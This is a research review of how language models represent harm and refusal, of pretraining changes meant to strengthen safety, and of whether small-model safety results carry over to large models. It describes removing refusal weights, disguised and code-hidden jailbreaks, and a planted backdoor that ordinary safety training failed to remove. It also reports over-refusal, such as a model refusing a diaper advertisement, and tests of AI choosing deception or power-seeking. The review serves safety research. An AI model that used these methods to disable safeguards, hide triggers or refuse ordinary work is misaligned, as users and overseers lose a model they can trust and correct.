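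They also tried the reverse, removing the weights that Qwen2.5 14B used to detect harm. Afterwards the model called none of the harmful prompts harmful but still refused 81% of harmful requests. It also called none of the harmless prompts harmful, so it may only have lost the tendency to answer "yes", and the result doesn't prove that it refuses without judging harm. They could not remove detection from Llama without ruining its general abilities.

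Refusal was much easier to locate than the weights behind harmful answers, which were spread over at least half of the layers. Disabling refusal took changes to only five to seven consecutive layers, between 11% and 16% of each model's depth. Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate in front of abilities that remain intact. That would explain why a model can recognise harm and still refuse the wrong requests, since cues other than harm could trigger refusal.

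### What changes between the base model and the tuned one

To see whether tuning creates this arrangement, Orgad and colleagues repeated the removal on base models. They measured how far they could reduce harmful answers while losing at most 5 percentage points of accuracy on trivia.

| Model | Reduction, base version | Reduction, tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 92% |
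| Qwen2.5 14B | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 94% |

The researchers conclude that tuned models in every family separate harmful answers from other abilities substantially better, but the difference for Qwen is tiny. The Qwen base models already refused or added warnings in 40% to 48% of cases, which suggests that their pretraining data contained examples of safe behaviour. If so, the Qwen base models are poor examples of models without safety training. Mistral's tuned version had no explicit safety training and still improved a great deal, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers disabled refusal.

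OLMo 3 7B allows a finer comparison because its developers published copies of the model from each stage of training. These stages include mid-training, which is further pretraining on selected text, and a long-context stage, which teaches the model to handle long documents.

| Stage of OLMo 3 7B | Reduction in harmful answers | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37% | not tested |
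| Mid-training | 46% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 70% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Direct preference optimization | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

More than half of the total gain came before supervised fine-tuning began. Orgad and colleagues draw their main conclusion from the last column. They argue that supervised fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to refuse, and that later preference training reorganises how the model produces harmful answers.

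The size of that jump depends heavily on how much accuracy loss one allows. An earlier version of the paper set the limit at 10% of each model's own accuracy, which is about 4.4 percentage points here instead of 5. Under that limit, with refusal disabled, the reduction was 29% after supervised fine-tuning and only 37% after preference optimization. At looser limits the gap was large again, so preference training probably changed something. But the stages also differ in data and length, and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that finding the cause would take a more controlled experiment.

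### Separation by model size

An appendix compares the tuned Qwen2.5 models at four sizes. It plots harmful answers against general ability as the researchers remove more weights, and describes the curves without giving a table of values. The researchers could not separate harmful answers from general ability in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They could in the 7-billion-parameter model, but its general ability fell significantly. The separation was best in the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models.

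Orgad and colleagues conclude that the weights behind harmful answers are more separate from those behind other abilities in larger models. This may mean that a weak model has only scattered associations with harm rather than a unified way of handling it. But a small model also has fewer weights, so each may serve several purposes. Removing the weights behind harmful answers would then damage other abilities however well the model understood harm. The researchers couldn't isolate factual knowledge in the larger models, which certainly have it, so weak separation doesn't by itself show that a model lacks understanding.

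The comparison also left refusal in place, so part of the trend may reflect stronger refusals in larger models. When the researchers disabled refusal in their main experiments, the 32-billion-parameter model kept more of its ability to write harmful answers than the 14-billion one, scoring 0.46 against 0.13. They warn against reading much into such differences, since they did not search for the best settings for each model. Size is evidently not the only influence, because Llama 3.1 8B separated with little loss although it is barely larger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

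### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

The steering experiments in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found a similar division in the activations of tuned models, between a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Both directions come from the same prompts, the harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from the last formatting token after it, just before the model replies.

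Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared the two directions at each layer of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar between layers 20 and 28, so a similarity figure means little without the layer. The researchers derived both directions from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 ordinary conversation prompts. Vocabulary alone probably separates the two sets of prompts well, as it does AdvBench and Alpaca, so the "harmfulness" direction may partly track AdvBench's wording.

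They then examined disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. One kind of disguise weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong, which is consistent with the model detecting the harm but failing to act on it. Another weakened the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active. Since the model still answered those requests, the strength of the refusal direction at one layer can't fully determine whether a model refuses. A third kind, which hid the request in computer code, weakened both signals.

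While the model was writing its harmful answer, the signals for harm and refusal returned strongly with the first two disguises but only moderately with the code disguise. Chua and colleagues infer that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it, too late to refuse. The returning signals could reflect real understanding, but they could also be a response to alarming words in the answer that the disguise had removed from the request.

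### Refusal directions before and after tuning

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, tuning could change one much more than the other. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compared refusal directions in the base and tuned versions of three models. It derived a direction from each version using AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, then added it to the tuned model's activations or removed it from them. The table gives the share of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts that each tuned model refused.

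| Tuned model | Harmful, unchanged | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |

In the two larger models, the base model's refusal direction had little effect on refusal after tuning, and the paper concludes that tuning changes the direction. It draws the same conclusion for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, even though removing the base direction there eliminated most refusals of harmful prompts.

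The comparison is too limited to show that tuning a weak model only attaches refusal to whatever already separated AdvBench from Alpaca, which could be little more than vocabulary, or that stronger models develop something new. The three models come from different developers, who tuned them differently, and only one is small. Llama's base direction also came from an earlier token than its tuned direction, which may have made the two less alike. For the other two models, both directions came from the same layer and token.

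The base models also showed little refusal for the method to remove. The Llama base model refused only 21% of the harmful prompts, and removing its own direction lowered this to 17%. Because that direction was chosen for its effect on a behaviour the model barely has, it may not be the one that tuning later builds on.

Another result for Llama suggests that tuning builds on something in the base model. The researchers took a refusal direction from Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned by another organisation, and added it to Meta's own fine-tuned version. Meta's model then refused 98% of harmless prompts. The two organisations used different training data, but their tuning produced directions similar enough for one to work in the other's model, at least in this case. The shared base model is a likely reason, although both datasets probably also contained similar refusals.

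The harmfulness direction seems to change less, since Tsatsos's probes for harm still worked after tuning. These studies suggest that tuning largely keeps a base model's way of separating harmful from harmless requests and adds a mostly new signal for refusal. How closely the refusal signal matches that separation would then depend on the tuning examples.

### Training the two to move together

Chua and colleagues designed a training method, HARC, to align them. For harmful prompts it adds the loss

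*L* = max(0, *m* − *p*_harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*_refusal),

where *p*_harm and *p*_refusal measure how closely the activations point along each direction and *m* is a target value. The loss is zero only when both reach the target. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive value of either. The method applies similar losses to the activations while the model writes its response, and also trains the model on written refusals.

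The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts and refusals. It shows how often the models answered disguised harmful requests, averaged over four kinds of disguise, and how often they refused harmless prompts from two collections, XSTest and CoCoNot.

| Model | Disguised requests answered | XSTest over-refusal | CoCoNot over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, as released | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
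| with ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| with HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, as released | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| with ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| with HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made both models answer fewer disguised requests on average, although they answered more of those hidden in computer code. It also made them refuse many more harmless prompts. HARC reduced harmful answers further and also reduced refusals of harmless prompts, except for Llama on CoCoNot. A general shift towards refusal could not have reduced both, so the models must have had information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, and their original tuning did not fully use it.

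The link between the two directions may not be the only reason HARC reduces over-refusal. HARC also penalises the model for changing its responses to harmless prompts, and ordinary fine-tuning had no such penalty. The penalty alone could prevent much of the over-refusal, but Chua and colleagues did not vary its strength, so its contribution is unclear.

HARC also worked on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Before the new training, the larger Llama model answered 69% of harmful requests hidden in code, while the 8-billion-parameter model answered 35%. Chua and colleagues suggest that larger models comply more because they understand such prompts better. After HARC, the larger model answered 24% and the smaller one 29%.

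Requests hidden in code remained the hardest for HARC to stop because they produced almost no harmfulness signal for the training to strengthen. Chua and colleagues note that their method can only amplify a signal the model already has from pretraining and instruction tuning. They tested no model below 7 billion parameters, where that signal may be too weak or too hard to find for the method to help.

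## Changing what the base model learns about harm

A tuning method that amplifies a model's own signal for harm can do little if pretraining left hardly any signal. In that case, changing the pretraining text may help. Several groups have pretrained models of the same size on different text, so any difference in how well later training works can't be due to the number of parameters.

The obvious change is to leave harmful text out of the pretraining data. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that removing toxic documents made a model write less toxic text, and that stricter filters worked better. But *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that such filtering also made a model worse at identifying toxicity. Filtering seems to remove part of the model's concept of toxicity along with its habit of writing toxic text. Developers still filter pretraining data.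 The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering "not safe for work" content from a recent model's data and planned filters for individual harms.

### Adding toxic text to a small model

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues did the reverse. They pretrained OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, plus posts from the forum 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from about 20 to 26 billion tokens.

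Their reasoning starts from the fact that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so some features must share directions. They define the entanglement of feature *i* as

*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|,

where each *v* is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. A value near 1 means that the feature nearly coincides with another. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as Li, Chen and colleagues made it more common in the training data. If toxicity is rare in a clean corpus, its direction may overlap with unrelated concepts, and pushing a model away from toxicity would then damage those too.

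Linear probes were used to look for a clearer representation of toxicity in OLMo-1B. Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan text were about one percentage point more accurate on average than those on the clean model (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more of them reached high accuracy. Some of this gain may come from vocabulary. Of the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction, about 6 were toxic in the clean model and 11 in the 4chan model. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" but also "Jews", which is the name of a group, not an insult, so the direction may partly track which people a text mentions.

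The effect on behaviour was much larger. The table gives automatic toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and benign statements. Steering here pushes the model away from toxicity while it writes.

| Method of reducing toxicity | Clean pretraining | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
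| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The 4chan model started out more toxic than the clean model and ended up less toxic with every method. Weak steering barely affected its ability to predict ordinary web text. Strong steering, which produced the score of 2.6, damaged that ability more than it did in the clean model.

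With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text. It rose at higher percentages but stayed below the clean model's. With the two kinds of fine-tuning, toxicity was lowest at 10% or 15%, depending on the test, and every score had risen again by 20%. With supervised fine-tuning, adding 4chan text never lowered toxicity by more than about 2 points.

These results are about writing toxic text, not refusing requests, and the fine-tuning used general instruction and preference data instead of safety examples. Li, Chen and colleagues didn't test lookalikes or paraphrases of harmful requests. They did test 200 AdvBench requests with strings of characters optimised to make the model comply. Without steering, the attack worked on 80% of requests for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. With strong steering, it worked on 46% and 38.5%, though with 200 prompts the latter gap could be chance.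 Abusive forum posts also can't teach a model much about fraud or poisoning.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a similar effect with a different kind of bad example. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters and asked what an AI would do in situations where deceiving people or seizing resources is tempting. The ordinary base model chose the bad option 45% of the time. Filtering out text about AI lowered this to 31%, and adding stories of well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Adding stories of badly behaved AI raised it to 51%, but after both models were tuned in the same way, the model trained on those stories chose the bad option less often than the ordinary one. The experiment tested an AI's own conduct, so it included no lookalikes or reworded harmful requests.

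### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Adding 4chan text gives a model the concept and the habit together, and leaves later training to suppress the habit. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to supply the concept alone. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and altered the harmful part in three ways:

- A language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 to explain its risks or context. A web page showing a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
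- Text with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses and gives a reason.
- Those dialogues in turn became "moral education", articles that explain why the behaviour is wrong.

They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures, then instruction-tuned them on data that included safety examples. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning tends to erode refusals. The table shows harmful compliance after this last step.

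| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model worse, which Maini and colleagues attribute to the model never having seen unsafe patterns. We would expect this if safety tuning needs a concept of harm to build on. But before the mathematics fine-tuning, models pretrained on ordinary web text and on the full altered mixture both answered almost no harmful requests. The altered text made refusals last longer, but the model didn't need it to learn them.

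The refusal dialogues are also a form of safety tuning, so the drop of 8.5 percentage points when they were added may come from practice at refusing rather than a better understanding of harm. Results from the rewritten text are better evidence that a model has learned the concept of harm, because that text contains explanations and few refusals for the model to copy.

Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests about harmful-sounding topics from the PHTest collection and found no increase in over-refusal. They did not paraphrase the harmful requests.

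A later test of their released model, SafeLM, was less favourable. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that SafeLM refused to write an advertisement for diapers because the product was for children. It scored 13% on a test of following precise instructions, against 27% for their own standard model. They attribute the low score to severe over-refusal. The two models differed in tuning data as well as pretraining, so the altered pretraining text may not be the cause.

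### Refusing whatever is unfamiliar

A model can also learn to refuse a subject because it knows almost nothing about it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models on data with the medical words and phrases removed, then trained them to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. These models refused new medical questions about twice as often as a model pretrained on unfiltered data, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. When Rathi and Radford removed whole medical documents instead, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

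This seems to contradict Li, Chen and colleagues, but Rathi and Radford offer a way to reconcile the two results. Their model only had to separate words it had been trained on from words it hadn't. Toxicity is harder to separate because a clean corpus still contains the words found in toxic text, but in other contexts. Consistent with this, probes on the filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text nearly as well as probes on the ordinary model, but did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

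Unfamiliarity is therefore a surface cue that can replace a concept when a whole subject is off limits. It should fail to separate harmful questions from harmless ones that resemble them, since a question about treating a poisoning would be as unfamiliar as one about causing it. Rathi and Radford did not test paraphrases or such pairs.

Filtering can also leave dangerous knowledge behind. Li, Tang and colleagues invented a set of drugs and their effects, where the only harmful act was telling someone which drug causes a given injury. They pretrained models of 135 million parameters without any such statements, but kept the ordinary warnings that a drug has a harmful effect. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, it completed 31% of harmful requests correctly, because it could use the warnings to work back from an injury to the drug that causes it. Removing every mention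 of harmful effects almost stopped this, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

After safety tuning, all the models in this world refused harmful requests made directly, including the one that had never read about a harmful effect. A model evidently doesn't need a prior concept of harm to learn to refuse familiar requests. Since the researchers wrote the requests from templates, this result doesn't show that the same model could handle unfamiliar wording.

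### When the altered text appears

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reuses the altered text from *Safety Pretraining* and varies when it enters pretraining. The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Some models trained from the start on a mixture that included the rewrites, refusals and moral education. Others trained on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining and then switched to the mixture, and the rest never switched. All of them then received the same instruction and safety training.

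In one version of the experiment, the researchers also scattered a special warning marker through harmful passages. The marker can then be used to guide generation. The model keeps several candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to produce the marker next. The table shows which starting point worked best with ordinary and with guided generation.

| Measure | Ordinary generation | Guided generation |
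|---|---|---|
| Harmful text from the base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful compliance after safety tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| The same after mathematics fine-tuning | 20% | 0% |
| The same under attack with optimised strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |
| Over-refusal of everyday instructions | 0% or 20%, slightly | Later starts, slightly |

With ordinary generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt. This agrees with the results of Maini and colleagues and again suggests that removing all harmful text leaves a gap in what the model learns about harm.

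The researchers also trained probes to separate safe from unsafe web passages. The probes' AUC was higher when the altered text appeared earlier, but the improvement was slight without the marker. The larger improvement with the marker is unsurprising, because those models had been trained to predict a label for harmful text. Probes on the first layer showed similar trends, so some of the improvement may come from better detection of vocabulary. The researchers report no text-only baseline that would test this.

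Starting at 0% gave the clearest internal separation, measured by AUC, but with ordinary generation a later start gave the lowest harmful compliance. Guided generation, which uses the model's own prediction of the marker, usually benefited from the earliest start. As in the studies of tuned models, representing harm was not enough to ensure good behaviour.

The researchers think a delay helps because a model should learn language and general knowledge before it learns about safety. They acknowledge that a later start also means less altered text in total, but note that safety did not rise or fall steadily with the amount. The reported variation for harmful compliance comes from repeated sampling of the models' answers and doesn't include variation between pretraining runs, so a difference between starting at 20% and at 60% could be due to chance in a single run.

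They measured over-refusal only on everyday instructions from Alpaca, with no lookalikes, and did not paraphrase the harmful requests.

### Safety labels at four model sizes

Li, Tang and colleagues ran the most useful comparison for weak base models, varying both the data and the number of parameters. They inserted a short label after every passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining text, marking the passage as safe or as a specific type of unsafe content. During tuning, the models learned to write these labels in their own answers and to stop after an unsafe one. They gave other models the labels only during tuning.

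At 1.7 billion parameters, labels in pretraining raised the share of unsafe responses that the model recognised from 80% to 91%, while the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that were correct fell from 98% to 95%. The researchers then wrote the first few characters of a harmful answer and let each model continue:

| Labels in pretraining | Labels in tuning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% |
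| Yes | No | 65.5% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% |

Labels in pretraining helped only when tuning trained the model to use them. Tuning alone provided most of the benefit.

Li, Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison at 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters. Models that had seen labels in pretraining classified text better at every size. Models that had seen labels only in tuning improved rapidly with size, which the researchers attribute to larger models learning more from a limited set of tuning examples. Wu and Wei found the same advantage with their probes. A small model seems to need more examples of harm than safety tuning usually provides, and pretraining is one way to supply them.

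Part of a small model's weakness therefore comes from its data, and developers can fix that part without adding parameters. It is less clear how much of the improvement reflects an understanding of harm. The labels came from a classifier with 0.6 billion parameters that wrongly flagged about 15% of XSTest's safe prompts, so the models may have learned its mistakes. Li, Tang and colleagues used XSTest to test classification but measured over-refusal only on 300 everyday instructions, and they did not reword harmful requests. A stricter test would give each of these base models the same refusal examples, as Kim and Kim did, and then compare their answers to safe prompts that look harmful and to reworded harmful requests.

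Such a repair may not require pretraining a model from scratch. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit when they added their stories of well-behaved AI only in the last 10% of base-model training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) similarly proposes training an existing base model further on structured documents and worked reasoning about safety before any tuning begins.

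## Whether small-model safety results predict large-model results

Most of these changes to pretraining were tested on models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, but developers usually want to know about much larger ones. Suppose one safety method lowers harmful compliance by 20 percentage points in a 1-billion-parameter model, and another lowers it by 15. A developer might conclude that the first method will also work at 100 billion parameters, that it will still outperform the other at that size, or that it will again lower harmful compliance by about 20 points.

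These conclusions need different assumptions. Let *e*(*N*) be the improvement a method brings in a model with *N* parameters. The method works at a given size if *e*(*N*) is above zero, and it beats a rival if its *e*(*N*) is larger. Predicting the size of the effect also requires a formula for how *e*(*N*) changes with *N*.

### The effort needed to reach a safety target

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, looked for such a formula, though for the effort a method requires and not for the improvement it brings. The proposed law is

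*B*(*N*) = *aN*^*α*,

where *B* is the training effort needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target, *a* sets the overall level, and *α* determines how fast the effort grows with size. If *α* is 0.48, a model 100 times larger needs 100^0.48, or about 9 times, the effort. A developer whose training budget grew in proportion to model size could then spend a much smaller share of it on safety. If *α* were above 1, the share would have to grow.

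Canale estimated *α* on seven Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received the same low-rank tuning to correct one kind of bad answer, and every test question offered two answers. Effort was measured as the compute a model used before its rate of bad answers met the target and still met it at the next check. The model's score on a general knowledge test also had to stay within 2 points of its starting score.

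| Behaviour | Bad answer | Target rate | *α* (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Choosing the false answer | 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) |
| Stated dispositions | Choosing a risky answer, such as seeking power | 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with the view the user has stated | 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) |

The intervals are wide enough to account for running five analyses at once. Canale concludes that scaling helps only if the whole interval lies below 0.9, as it does for truthfulness and stated dispositions. The result for sycophancy is undetermined because, based on its interval, a model 100 times larger could need anywhere from 11 to about 350 times the effort. Two more runs at 72 billion parameters lowered the sycophancy estimate to 0.83 but did not settle the question.

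None of these exponents describes refusal of harmful requests. Canale tried a jailbreak category during development but dropped it before registering the study, and set no limit on over-refusal. The nearest result is a separate analysis of public data on Pythia models that other researchers trained to classify text, for example as spam. The compute needed to bring an automated attack's success rate down to 10% grew as *N*^0.60. But those classifiers had at most 2.6 billion parameters, the training recipe changed with size, and classifying spam doesn't require judging whether a request is harmful.

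The exponents are for compute, and each training example takes more compute in a larger model. The number of examples needed for stated dispositions fell as *N*^(−0.52), so a model 100 times larger needed about one eleventh as many. Wu and Wei's probes for harm also needed far fewer labels in larger models. If refusal followed the same pattern, tests on a small model could overestimate how much safety data a method would need in a large one.

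The large models' advantage on truthfulness comes partly from their starting point. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%, which was already close to the target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent, measured the same way, rose from 0.09 to 0.57, and its interval became too wide to support a conclusion. A study of refusal would face the same difficulty if stronger base models declined more harmful requests before safety tuning.

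A fault that becomes more common with model size can still take few examples to correct. The untrained models agreed with the user's stated view 61% of the time at the smallest size and 96% at the largest, yet the two extra runs at 72 billion parameters needed only 128 to 256 examples to reach the target. How often untrained models misbehave is therefore a poor guide to how hard the behaviour is to train away.

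### Why fits on small models can underestimate growth

Safety training has to correct several kinds of failure, and the effort for each may grow at its own rate. The total is then a sum of power laws:

*B*(*N*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*N*^(*α*ᵢ).

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the slope of this curve at any size is the average of the exponents, weighted by each failure's share of the total effort. As models grow, the failures with the largest exponents take up more of the total, so the slope rises. Canale proves that the slope increases at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents:

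d(slope) / d(ln *N*) = Σ *w*ᵢ(*α*ᵢ − slope)²,

where *w*ᵢ is each failure's share. A variance can't be negative, so the curve can only bend upwards, and a straight line fitted to small models will fall below it at larger sizes.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the effort is 9*N*^0.2 + *N*^1.2, where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. The second term represents the second kind of failure, and it accounts for only a tenth of the effort at 1 billion parameters. The fitted line in the table passes through the values for 1 and 10 billion parameters, which gives an exponent of 0.48.

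| Parameters (billions) | True effort | Effort predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 274 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 4,017 | 273 |

The line fits both small models exactly but predicts a third of the true effort at 100 billion parameters and a fifteenth at 1 trillion.

Canale's measurements show signs of such a bend. Without the two smallest models, the exponent for stated dispositions rises from 0.48 to 0.71, and a curved fit puts the slope at 72 billion parameters at 0.99 (95% interval 0.63 to 1.33). These fits were exploratory, and the smallest model is a special case because it lost general knowledge during training and met the target in only one of its six runs on truthfulness and dispositions. Still, the small models probably lower the overall exponent considerably, and at the top of the range the effort may grow as fast as model size.

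Refusal could plausibly behave like the invented case, since larger models can understand and answer disguised requests that very small ones cannot. But the proof covers only failures for which the effort follows a fixed power law. If small models over-refuse partly because they misread ordinary questions, that problem might disappear in larger models, and a fit on small models would then overestimate the effort.

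The fit omits failures that nobody detects. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When the safety training included the trigger, between 128 and 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. Without the trigger, training on up to 4,096 examples removed it only in the 3-billion-parameter model. A developer who tested only that model would have concluded that ordinary safety training removes backdoors. With one run per size, the success at 3 billion may have been luck.

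### Moving an intervention from a small model to a large one

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. They argue in *Position* that small and large models represent concepts in similar ways, so an intervention developed on one should carry over to the other. They therefore want governments to require any company that releases a frontier model to release a small "analog" as well, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, trained on the same data and distilled from the large model. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the analog. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

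Their main evidence is two experiments from 2025 that moved steering vectors, the directions added to a model's activations, from one model to another. In one, Oozeer and colleagues found a vector that suppressed a backdoor in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They then trained a small network to translate activations between models and used it to move the vector to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In both, the backdoor had fired almost every time before the vector was added and fired less than 5% of the time afterwards. In the other experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues reported that the method also worked for refusal and five other behaviours, with results usually within 5% to 10% of those from a vector made in the larger model.

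In the other experiment, a group led by Lee translated vectors from one model to another by comparing how the two models represent individual tokens. Seven vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters affected the 8-billion-parameter model much as its own vectors did. A vector for reducing toxicity also worked when the group moved it from one GPT-2 model to the next size up. Each experiment cost less than $80 in computing time.

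These results are encouraging about whether a method works at all, but the jumps in size are small. The largest is eightfold, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, while the proposed analogs would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the models they stand for. Lee's group found similar token representations in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but that doesn't show that a safety intervention would work. Upadhyay and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they say that methods developed on small models generalise effectively to frontier-scale systems. They work for the company Martian, whose researcher Narmeen Oozeer is an author of the proposal and the lead author of the backdoor experiment.

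A later study covers larger models. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, looked for directions linked to harmful tool calls, such as filtering job applicants by the neighbourhood they live in. They moved these directions from 8 to 70 billion parameters in Llama 3.1, from 9 to 27 billion in Qwen3.5 and from 8 to 14 billion in Ministral 3. To do so, they ran both models on the same harmless prompts and fitted a linear map *W* from the small model's activations to the large model's. The small model's direction *d* then becomes

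*d*′ = *Wd* / ‖*Wd*‖.

Bonás and colleagues report that the transfers succeeded, including the one to 70 billion parameters. Because they fitted the map without any harmful prompts, its success suggests that the two models organise this kind of behaviour in related ways. But fitting the map requires the large model's activations, and the researchers also chose the layer and strength of the intervention by testing the large model. The method therefore lets researchers reuse work done on a small model, but they can't use it to predict the outcome without access to the large one.

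### A safety vector from the larger model

Transfer can also run from large to small. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, computed a "safety vector" in the way that Arditi and colleagues computed refusal directions, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions. They then changed the model's weights permanently so that its activations moved along this vector:

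*W*′ = *W* + *α*·*s*·*w*ᵀ,

where *s* is the safety vector scaled to length 1, *w* is the average row of the weight matrix, and *α* here is the strength of the change. The tuned Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters have activations of the same length, so each could use the other's vector without any translation. The table shows how often disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak succeeded.

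| Tuned Qwen2.5 model | Unchanged | With its own vector | With the other model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 91.8% | 58.8% | not tested |
| 3B | 93.7% | 61.5% | not tested |
| 7B | 90.7% | 36.7% | not tested |
| 14B | 81.2% | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| 32B | 83.3% | 72.6% | 76.9% |

The 14-billion-parameter model resisted more attacks with the 32-billion model's vector than with its own. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned a better and more distinct representation of safety. That would fit the evidence that probes for harm work better in larger base models. The borrowed vector may instead have pushed the 14-billion model harder towards refusing. Tests on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison included none.

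The same table shows that small models can be a poor guide to the size of an effect. With their own vectors, the four smaller models cut successful attacks by 32 to 54 percentage points. A developer would expect a similar fall at 32 billion parameters, but it was only 11 points. The small-model results correctly predicted that the method would help but overestimated how much.

The side effects also varied with model size. The share of ordinary instructions that the model answered fell by 7 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters, but by only about 1 point at 3, 7 and 14 billion. Testing only the smallest model would have overstated the method's side effects on the larger ones.

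### What small models alone can't establish

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, explain why such surprises are hard to rule out in advance. They treat a change to a model's training as a treatment whose effect is

*τ* = E[*y* with the change] − E[*y* without it],

where *y* is the outcome of interest and E[ ] is its average over random variation in training. The effect belongs to one particular training recipe, and the recipe includes the model's size. A good experiment on small models can show that the change caused the effect in those models, and repeating it can make the estimate precise. Whether the effect is the same in a large model is a separate question, which König and colleagues say experiments on small models alone can't answer. Somebody has to check at a larger scale.

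Small models can sometimes predict how much larger ones will perform. DeepSeek's researchers, for instance, accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But most such successes concern how well a model predicts text, which improves smoothly with size. Predictions of scores on particular tasks have a mixed record, and several studies found that a scaling law stopped holding when the mix of pretraining data changed. Upadhyay and colleagues cite the smooth improvement in text prediction as a reason to expect safety methods to transfer to larger models. This is weak support, because harmful compliance and over-refusal are much more like task scores than like text prediction, and they depend heavily on the tuning data.

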